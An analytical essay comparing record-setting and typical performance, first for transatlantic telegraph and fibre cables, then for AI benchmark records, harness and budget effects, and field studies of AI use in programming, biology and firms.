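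Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, collected cotton prices, freight charges and shipments for 604 working days, covering the year before the transatlantic cable opened and the year after. Newspapers in New York and Liverpool printed the date of their latest foreign prices, so she could work out how old the news was each day. The average age fell from 10.0 working days to 1.3. A signal crossed the ocean in minutes, but foreign prices still took about a day to appear in the newspapers because operators had to retransmit messages at several stations.

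This was a jump in what ordinary merchants knew, and it happened almost as soon as the cable opened. Kaukiainen's figures for New York imply that the delay had been falling by about a third of a day each year, or 2.1 per cent. The cable therefore brought about 30 years of progress at once on a linear trend, and nearly 100 on an exponential one. (The estimate is rough, because his figures are the shortest delays for news going east and hers are average delays for news going west.)

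Prices in the two cities also moved closer together:

| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average price gap, pence per pound of cotton | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Variance of the gap | 3.36 | 0.25 |
| Average daily exports, bales | 460 | 632 |

The average gap fell by 35 per cent and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, by 93 per cent. Steinwender estimates that the efficiency gain was worth 8 per cent of the value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of the gain came from sending cotton at better times, and the rest from sending more.

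A comparison of one year with the next could easily reflect changes other than the cable, especially since the American Civil War had ended only in 1865. Cotton production in both years was about half its pre-war level. Steinwender deducted transport costs, controlled for the supply of cotton reaching New York and excluded four weeks in 1866 when fear of a war between Austria and Prussia had stopped exports. The variance of the price gap still fell by about nine tenths. Her best evidence comes from weather that delayed some steamships and not others. Even before the cable, the price gap varied more when the news was older, and it varied more again when the cable temporarily broke down. It is hard to see how recovery from the war could produce that pattern. The evidence for a rise in exports is weaker, because she had only a year of data on each side.

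Most merchants could benefit from the telegraph without sending a telegram. The cotton exchanges had newsrooms where members could read a free summary of cabled news, including prices. One message giving the price of cotton in Liverpool could therefore inform a whole market, whereas a fast ship helps only the people aboard. A better sea chart could speed up a thousand captains in the same way, but the improvement here depended on a single expensive machine that few people used directly.

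The 1858 cable fits the claim that records jump while typical practice moves slowly, because it set a record but brought no lasting improvement. In 1866, however, the average age of news improved abruptly along with the record, which is evidence against the claim. But people who could not afford a private message still waited more than a week for a letter.

### Capacity grew without a jump

A short message could not get much faster once electric signals were crossing the ocean, but the amount of information a cable carried could keep growing. Atlantic Cable gives speeds of 40 words a minute for long cables in 1898 and about 400 for a cable from Newfoundland to the Azores in 1928. Later engineers measured capacity in bits per second. A common yardstick is the bandwidth-distance product:

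bandwidth-distance product = data rate × distance

The distance matters because signals weaken and blur as they travel, so a design can often trade a higher rate for a shorter reach.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no discontinuity of ten years or more in bandwidth multiplied by distance, either across all technologies between 1840 and 2015 or for optical fibre alone between 1975 and 2000. It also found none in total bandwidth across the Atlantic between 1956 and 2018. The first result depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. If growth had been a constant percentage, the arrival of optical fibre was a 27-year discontinuity. AI Impacts prefers a curve with a rising growth rate, which shows no such jump. Since January 2023 the page has carried a warning about uncorrected errors, although the group doubts that they affect its conclusion.

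A better reason to doubt the 27 years is that the data omit many smaller improvements. In 1975 the most advanced copper system carried 274 megabits (million bits) a second, with about one kilometre between the repeaters that restored the signal. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 megabits a second, but its repeaters could be up to ten kilometres apart. Its bandwidth-distance product was therefore 450, about 1.6 times copper's 274. At the growth rate of the time, 11 per cent a year, that was less than five years of progress. Signals also travel more slowly in fibre, at about 70 per cent of the speed of light in a vacuum, compared with about 80 per cent in a good copper cable.

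Transatlantic bandwidth grew rapidly between 1996 and 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suspects that heavy investment during the dot-com boom caused both. Several companies built cables at the same time, expecting demand that took years to arrive, so capacity was well above what people used.

### Laboratory fibre and working cables

A one-off record in capacity should appear in a laboratory, because a research team can use equipment that nobody would put on the seabed. In 2001 a team at the Japanese company NEC sent 10.9 terabits (trillion bits) a second through one fibre. *Impact of growth on submarine*, a presentation on cable technology, gives typical submarine cable designs of about 50 channels of 10 gigabits (billion bits) a second in the early 2000s, or half a terabit in total, and 80 channels of 100 gigabits in the mid-2010s, or 8 terabits. Working cables were therefore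 still somewhat short of NEC's figure about 14 years later.

But NEC's signal travelled 117 kilometres, and an Atlantic cable covers more than 6,000. Over a comparable distance, the lag between laboratory and service was about half as long. In 2011 researchers at TE SubCom, an American cable manufacturer, sent 20 terabits a second over 6,860 kilometres of fibre in a laboratory. In 2018 MAREA, a cable the same company built for Microsoft, Meta and a Spanish partner, went into service between Virginia and Spain. TelcoNews gives its capacity as 160 terabits a second. The cable has eight pairs of fibres, with one fibre in each pair for each direction, so each fibre carries 20 terabits a second, the rate reached in the laboratory seven years earlier.

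The next table compares these results with two more recent ones from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). The last column is in petabits per second multiplied by kilometres (one petabit is a thousand terabits).

| Result | Terabits per second in one fibre | Kilometres | Bandwidth × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC laboratory, 2001 | 10.9 | 117 | 1.3 |
| TE SubCom laboratory, 2011 | 20 | 6,860 | 137 |
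| MAREA, in service 2018 | 20 | about 6,600 | 132 |
| NICT laboratory, 2024 | 402 | 50 | 20 |
| NICT and Sumitomo Electric laboratory, 2025 | 1,020 | 1,808 | about 1,850 |

NICT's 2024 result set a record for the data rate through a standard fibre, at 20 times the rate of a MAREA fibre. But MAREA was more than six times better by bandwidth times distance, and had been carrying customers' traffic for six years. NICT's record was for a task that ocean cables do not perform. The 2025 experiment used a special fibre with 19 separate light-carrying cores and is far ahead on both measures. Each core carried about 54 terabits a second over 1,808 kilometres, which is still less bandwidth times distance than a single MAREA fibre achieves.

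Fibres with several cores produced the nearest thing to a jump in the laboratory record. By 2011 NEC had raised the rate through an ordinary single-core fibre to about 102 terabits a second, a gain of 25 per cent a year since 2001. In 2012 a team led by the Japanese telephone company NTT sent a petabit a second through a fibre with 12 cores. That was about nine years ahead of the single-core trend, just too little to count as a discontinuity. It was 2023 before Google and NEC announced what they called the first submarine cable with multicore fibre, and its fibres have two cores. Builders can add capacity more easily by putting more ordinary fibres in the cable. Meta's Anjana cable, which like MAREA runs between the United States and Spain, has 24 fibre pairs and a design capacity of 480 terabits a second. That is 20 terabits a second per pair, the same as MAREA.

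Laboratory records have been years ahead of commercial service but have not made large jumps, which weakens the general claim that records jump. Research groups compete for these records almost every year, with steady funding and largely shared methods, so each result usually improves only slightly on the last. These records also had no range threshold like the one behind the jump of 1919.

Counting in years also hides some of the unevenness. Gresser (2023), in *PPI's Trade Fact of the Week*, lists the capacity of TAT-8, the first fibre cable across the Atlantic, as 280 million bytes a second in 1988, though the cable was rated in bits. Between TAT-8 and MAREA, which carries 160 terabits a second, capacity grew more than half a million times in 30 years, or about 56 per cent a year. At that rate, a new cable with ten times the capacity of the last would have been only about five years of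 progress. To get ten years ahead of the trend within a single year, it would have needed about 130 times the capacity.

The 1858 telegraph cut the time for a 25-word message by a factor of about 56. That equaled two thousand years of progress at the slow rate at which ships had been improving. An equally large gain in the capacity of Atlantic cables would have equaled only about nine years of progress at the cables' previous rate, and AI Impacts would not have counted it as a discontinuity.

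## AI benchmark records: how they are set and what they measure

Scores on AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, depend on the conditions of the test, just as NEC's 2001 fibre record depended partly on the short distance its signal had to travel. A tester chooses a version of a model, a harness (the software that manages the model's tools, memory and number of attempts), a computing budget and a rule for counting successes. The record is the highest score that testers have chosen to publish from the combinations they tried.

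### What goes into a score

A larger budget usually buys a higher score. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best score of 24 per cent, at 20 cents a task, in a competition that strictly limited computing. Outside the competition, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the test, listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent for $2.20 a task. A system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54 per cent for $30 a task. These systems used different models, so spending doesn't explain the whole difference in scores, but a chart of record scores would show only the 54 per cent result.

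The rule for counting attempts can matter as much as the budget. *About FrontierMath* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a set of unsolved mathematical problems. Each model gets four runs at each problem, and one accepted solution is enough for credit. A model that solves a problem a third of the time has about an 80 per cent chance of getting credit for it, because 1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.80.

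Other tests measure consistency. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test of financial and business analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must lie between 62.5 and 91 per cent, and would be 91 if every question were equally hard (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). A model that succeeds once in four tries may be enough for people who can easily check its answers, but those who can't will care more about how often it is right on all five attempts.

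Companies can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a few favoured companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of votes.

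This simulated gain requires versions that really differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 100 points from picking the best of ten implies a standard deviation of about 65. Luck in the voting would add far less. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's rankings for late November, gives margins of error of up to about ten points for the leading models. If those are 95 per cent intervals, picking the best of ten identical models would gain about eight points. Eight points could still change a model's rank, because the top ten were within 26 points of each other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found an advantage when its researchers submitted identical or nearly identical models to the real Arena.

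The high-scoring version of a model is not always one that people can use. In April 2025, Meta took second place on Arena with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and did not release.

Finally, companies choose which test results to announce and how to compare themselves with rivals. OpenAI gave no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). In November, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on another test of professional work, but the two scores covered different numbers of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had attempted all 122, while Fable's leaderboard score excluded nine because they involved a fallback model. Including those nine could have changed Fable's score by several points.

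| Part of a record score | Does an ordinary user get it? |
|---|---|
| Model version | If the company releases it and the user pays for it |
| Harness | If the test used the same settings as the product |
| Computing budget | Seldom at the highest settings |
| Several attempts | Only if the user can recognise a correct answer |
| Choice among private versions | Only if the company releases the winner |

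### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must learn by experiment what the controls do and how to win, and they score higher for using fewer actions. To set a human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level, leaving out people who failed. The foundation says that humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent, so a perfect score is well above typical human performance.

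When the test came out in March 2026, AI models scored almost nothing. After a revision in April, the best result in ARC Prize's paper was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The technology site Noqta lists 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July.

GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is the same for all companies and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. It scored 99.9 per cent on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model has available as it works. That harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off.

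The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent on OpenAI's harness, 34 points above its best result on the standard one. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these results came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, up from Sol's 7.8.

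OpenAI's harness is probably closer than the standard one to what its customers use, so the higher score seems less of a stunt than the test run of the specially prepared TGV. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while Sol produced about a sixth as much text. Both features are on in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming product. OpenAI benefits from the argument that its harness reflects normal use, but the argument is reasonable. OpenAI's harness is better for estimating what Astra can do for its users on games like these, although the standard harness is better for comparing companies.

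However, those users would not normally spend that much. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all twelve of Astra's reported runs cost more. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much ordinary work.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95 per cent for Opus 5, the July model whose official score was 30.16 per cent. Because the developer is reporting on its own product, the claim needs an independent check on games the developer has not seen. If the claim is confirmed, most of the difference between 30 per cent in July and 99.9 per cent in September came from the software around the models.

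### Why a jump looks largest in the middle of the scale

If a model improves steadily on a test with tasks of varying difficulty, its percentage score usually follows an S-shaped curve. At first it fails almost everything. Then it passes many tasks of middling difficulty in quick succession, and at the end only a few hard ones remain. A common correction converts a score p, written as a fraction, to log-odds:

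log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A gain of one unit raises a model's score from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent, or from 38 per cent to 62 per cent. The next table applies this scale to the standard-harness scores on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6.3 | 1.7 |
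| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 |

Each gain is larger than the one before when measured in percentage points, with Astra's the largest, but the four are similar in log-odds, and Astra's is smaller than the two before it. All four were big improvements, since even the smallest tripled the odds of success, but they don't show a sudden acceleration in September.

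Log-odds have the opposite fault, exaggerating small differences near the ends of the scale. On OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 98.6 per cent at its maximum effort and 99.9 per cent at a lower setting. The difference may well be chance, but it comes to 2.7 log-odds units, more than any gain in the table.

The calculation in years doesn't work here either, because a six-month-old test has hardly any earlier trend. Between March and July, the record rose by about 7.5 percentage points a month. At that rate, Astra's 62.7 per cent was only three months ahead of schedule. But between March and the end of May, when Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the record rose by half a point a month, and at that rate Opus 5 was more than four years ahead. Scores on a new benchmark are also likely to stay flat at first, because its designers usually look for tasks that current models fail.

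### A forecast from older records

With longer histories it is possible to ask what a normal step looks like. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. They measured each step in log-odds and found that steps tended to shrink as records accumulated. In their fitted model, the typical size of the nth improvement on a benchmark is

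0.213 × n^(−0.573)

The first improvement is typically about 0.21 units and the fourth about 0.10. Actual improvements varied widely, and about 2 per cent of the model's predictions were wrong by a factor of more than seven. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that at most one improvement in fifty should be ten times the usual size. They considered sudden large improvements unlikely but did not rule them out.

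ARC-AGI-3 fits this forecast badly. Its four steps were about 5, 12, 14 and 14 times the typical size for their position. Under the model, the chance of a run of steps that large is about one in 2,500, even allowing for differences between benchmarks.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems with known answers, also rose much faster than the model would predict. The best score was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 per cent in September 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in between. Taken at face value, they are nearly seven units apart. Under the model, covering that distance would take more than a hundred successive records on average, which would have meant almost two a week.

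These two benchmarks are not a fair sample, since they drew attention partly for how fast their scores rose. The older data also come from a period when many research groups published small improvements, while a few companies now set most of the prominent records with entirely new models. Steps look larger when attempts are rarer or intermediate results are missing. Even so, forecasts for these tests based on the 2021 step sizes would have been badly wrong.

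Erdil and Sevilla's other conclusion has aged better. They saw no sign that progress on machine-learning benchmarks was slowing as scores approached their limits.

### Two, five or seventeen problems solved

In the same month that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, it scored 3 per cent on another mathematics benchmark from the same organisation, made up of problems with no known answers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how Bloom chose the benchmark's 68 conjectures from 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

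Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different harness settings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also lists the problems that anyone has solved.

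| What is counted | Solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Astra, one attempt each within the fixed budget | 2 |
| Astra, at least once in any of Epoch AI's attempts | 5 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 |

The five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, about eleven times the cost of the official run. Nearly all of that was spent on failed attempts. Astra's 14 successful attempts cost at most about $5,400 in total, but nobody knew beforehand which attempts would succeed. Someone who reads only about the solved problems could conclude that an important proof costs a few hundred dollars.

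Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at the two problems it solved in the official run. It solved a third problem in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each. It made two to five attempts at most of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

The fixed-budget score may understate what Astra can do in mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep earlier result that Lean's library lacked.

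Many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs in October, produced by a model the company had not made available. The first count is therefore the most useful for someone deciding whether to spend $300 on a similar problem, while the third is the best guide to what AI and mathematicians could achieve together at the frontier.

### Succeeding half the time or four times in five

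METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent reliability and 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

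Both figures describe the same runs of the same model. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The two published figures imply roughly

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 289 minutes)^0.585)

The curve puts the model's chance of success at 50 per cent for a 289-minute task, 43 per cent for an eight-hour task and 80 per cent for a 27-minute task. It gives 90 per cent at about seven minutes and 95 per cent at about two, but these last two figures are extrapolations and depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Even so, a company that needed nine correct results in ten could have given this model only jobs much shorter than the headline figure of 289 minutes.

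METR's 80 per cent time horizon sets a stricter reliability requirement, but it still describes one model in METR's harness, so a record on it does not measure typical practice. Time horizons and benchmark scores average results over tasks, whereas a measure of typical practice has to average over users.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of short and long tasks. An old model solves 80 per cent of the short ones and 10 per cent of the long ones, so it scores 45 per cent. A new model solves all the short ones and 40 per cent of the long ones, so it scores 70 per cent. If nine tenths of the tasks people give the models are short, the old model would succeed 73 per cent of the time in use and the new one 94 per cent. If a tenth of users then switch to the new model, the average success rate across all users rises by about two points, to 75.1 per cent, compared with a 25-point rise in the record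 score.

In this example, the users' average is higher than the record because their tasks are easier than the test's. It would be lower if their tasks were harder or their instructions less clear.

### Indexes of many tests

Combining many benchmarks makes a record less sensitive to any one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical model that gives each AI system a capability, and each test a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best predict the actual scores. This also corrects much of the distortion in percentage scores. But the trend Epoch AI publishes is still a record, because it follows the best model at each date.

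The best score was 162.5 on 9 June 2026 and 167 on 3 September, when Astra came out. Epoch AI puts the earlier trend at 14 points a year, or 3.3 points over those 86 days. The actual gain of 4.5 points was therefore 1.2 points above the trend, and

1.2 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.09 years, or about one month

Even that month of excess may come from estimation and rounding errors. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores when it adds results, and the score of OpenAI's o1 model differs by 0.4 points between two editions. The figure of 167 is also rounded by up to half a point. If both scores in the comparison were off by 0.4 points as well, the whole excess could disappear.

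On this index, a ten-year discontinuity would require a best score 140 points above trend. The index has risen by only about 41 points since GPT-4 in March 2023. As with the capacity of Atlantic cables, the earlier trend is so steep that almost no plausible advance would count. For a technology improving this fast, a threshold of several months ahead of trend makes more sense than one of ten years.

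Scores on an index can also change because its makers change the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Astra a score of 53 on the company's index in September. By November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in October. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that the new version relies heavily on secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight. The 12-point difference therefore reflects both better models and a different test.

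Arena's record hardly moved over the same autumn. Its top score was 1525 in mid-October, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), and 1527 in late November, a change well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, was still in seventh place in November, 24 points behind the leader. A gap of that size means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 53 per cent of the time. Older models may already give good answers to many of the questions people ask. If so, votes between two good answers can't reveal much about how models handle harder work.

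### Records by models that few people could use

In December 2024, OpenAI presented a version of its o3 model that broke the record on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives its results as 75 per cent at $200 a task and 88 per cent at more than $1,000. Customers got a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored 53 per cent at its medium setting. In November 2025, about eleven months after OpenAI's demonstration, Google's commercial product Gemini 3 Pro matched the 75 per cent for about 49 cents a task.

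Some later delays have been shorter. When OpenAI announced Astra in September 2026, it first gave access to a limited group of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Google's Gemini 4 Argon equalled Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis index at the end of September, before the public could use it. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google had given Argon to trusted cyber defenders while the company worked on safeguards. Less than three weeks later, Argon had received thousands of votes on Arena.

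Cost and engineering kept most record-setting ships and aircraft out of common use, but companies restrict some AI models because they consider them dangerous, so a price cut will not make those models widely available. In November OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers. The model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

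A restricted model can still affect many people, just as one telegram with the Liverpool cotton price could inform a whole market in New York. If Firefox's developers fix the flaws such a model finds, everyone who updates the browser will be safer, including people who have never used an AI model.

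## AI in ordinary use: trials, usage data and surveys

Nobody publishes a regular series on deployed capability, meaning what AI systems accomplish for ordinary users at the price and reliability those users get. The closest substitutes are experiments on people doing real work, logs of what programmers produce, and surveys of firms. All of them lag behind the models. The trials and programmer studies described here use data from spring 2026 or earlier, so none of them covers models such as GPT-6 Astra.

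### Programmers with and without AI

In an early trial at METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

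Their mistake is a reason for caution about any survey that asks people how much AI helps them. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median estimate was that AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. Both results are consistent with no effect. For the returning developers, the range is from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more.

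By then so many programmers relied on AI that the experiment no longer worked well. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put people off. Some participants struggled to say how long any single task had taken because they were running several AI agents at once. These agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

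A little holding back can hide most of the gain. Suppose the new developers withheld one task in five, AI would have halved the time for those tasks, and every task would have taken equally long by hand. The true saving would then be

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50 ≈ 13 per cent

and not 4. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. That seems right. The developers' reluctance to give up AI doesn't settle the matter, because those in the first trial also believed it had saved them time.

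### Novices in a laboratory

Benchmark scores in biology had led many people to expect that AI would make novices much more capable in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone through five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

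Nine successes are too few to show that AI had no effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

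People with AI ordered their first materials sooner, but they didn't order the correct ones more often, because the models frequently made mistakes. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Novices gained more on tasks they could do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. This is about a 3.4-fold increase; the paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the laboratory trial, but good answers on a computer are evidently not enough to get a beginner through weeks of practical work.

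### A company that set out to double its output

An average can jump when one decision covers everyone, as when a single owner refits a whole fleet. A software company came close to testing this in June 2025, when its chief technology officer gave several hundred engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each merged per month. A pull request is a batch of changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

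*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that includes the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Average output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but this took ten months. Output barely changed when the order went out. It rose by about 12 per cent when each developer started using AI, and kept rising as that developer used it more.

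AI probably caused only part of the doubling. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues estimate a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, give 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly different from no gain. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The effect is fairly certain to be positive, but its size is much less certain.

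Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. This difference may help explain why METR's first trial, which used mature projects, found a slowdown.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the engineers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to do. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The engineers undid changes no more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though some damage could take longer to appear.

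He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because few companies have unlimited budgets, so much new code and such enthusiastic management.

### From lines of code to software that people use

A merged pull request is several steps from a program that somebody uses, and the gains from AI shrink at almost every step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, then agents that work alongside a programmer, and finally agents that work alone. The data on agents end in December 2025, a month after Opus 4.5 came out.

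In the table, 1 means no change. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users. The middle column comes from a formula explained below.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete, observed | Autocomplete, formula | All three kinds of tool, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | – | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.51 | 1.54 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.8 |
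| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort, and neither is a good substitute for the other. A reviewer who receives twice as much code but has no more hours can't approve twice as much. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one can more easily replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25. If human effort stays the same and the previous step's output grows by a factor u, their numbers imply

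growth at the next step = (0.75 ÷ u³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where 0.75 and 0.25 are the weights on the earlier output and on human effort, and the power of three comes from (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25. If the amount of code doubles, the next step grows by a factor of 1.43. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by a factor of only 1.59. Applying the formula again at each later step gives the middle column.

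Demirer and colleagues chose the model's two parameters to fit these same figures, so the close match is not independent evidence for the model. Agents that work alongside a programmer multiplied the number of files changed by 2.87, well above the formula's ceiling of 1.59, probably because they do some of the later work themselves and so move the bottleneck closer to the release. Better tools could therefore increase releases by more than the 30 per cent achieved with the tools of 2025.

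These figures average each developer's percentage gain, so they don't measure the growth in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined output rises only 11 per cent. The difference matters here because the least active quarter of developers gained far more from agents working alongside them (217 per cent more commits) than the most active quarter did (62 per cent).

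Of these studies, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) comes closest to measuring typical practice, and it shows the smallest effects. It uses records from 718 firms up to March 2026, and its firm-wide averages include employees who rarely or never used the new tools. After a firm adopted agents, its programmers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests. The number of finished pieces of work showed no statistically significant rise, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision.

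Consumers have seen even less change so far. About 100,000 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025. Yet Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during the apps' first three months, in Apple's store or in the others they examined. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data do not show which explanation is right, and agents had been common for barely a year.

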